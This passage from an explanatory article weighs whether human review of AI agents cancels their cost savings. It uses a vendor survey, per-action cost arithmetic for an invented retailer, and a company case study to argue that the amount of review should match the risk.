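### Does so much review cancel the benefit?

Information Age reports that roughly 86% of the more than 1,600 IT and security leaders surveyed by Rubrik said overseeing agents manually took more effort than the agents saved. Rubrik sells AI security products, so it has an interest in that answer, but the complaint is plausible, because a business that needs people to check everything an agent does might as well have them do the work themselves.

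An upgrade review is cheaper because the operator pays for it once per version. Suppose the invented retailer's review costs £20,000 and the new version runs for 90 days. The agent takes 1.8 million actions in that time, so the review costs about 1p per action.

If the supplier changes the model every week, the cost of the same review would rise to about 14p per action, more than the 10p that a quick human check of every refund cost in the earlier example. The retailer could automate most of the tests, or skip some versions and properly review the ones it adopts. It shouldn't accept every new model automatically just because reviewing them all is expensive.

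Companies that match the amount of review to the risk report savings. IMDA records that Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, even though engineers still approve or carry out 40% of the work. This is the company's own account, which doesn't include an error rate.

A small shop may not be able to afford a review like this. At 50 refunds a day, £20,000 spread over 90 days comes to more than £4 per refund. The shop would probably do better to keep approving each refund itself and use the stronger model to prepare the cases.
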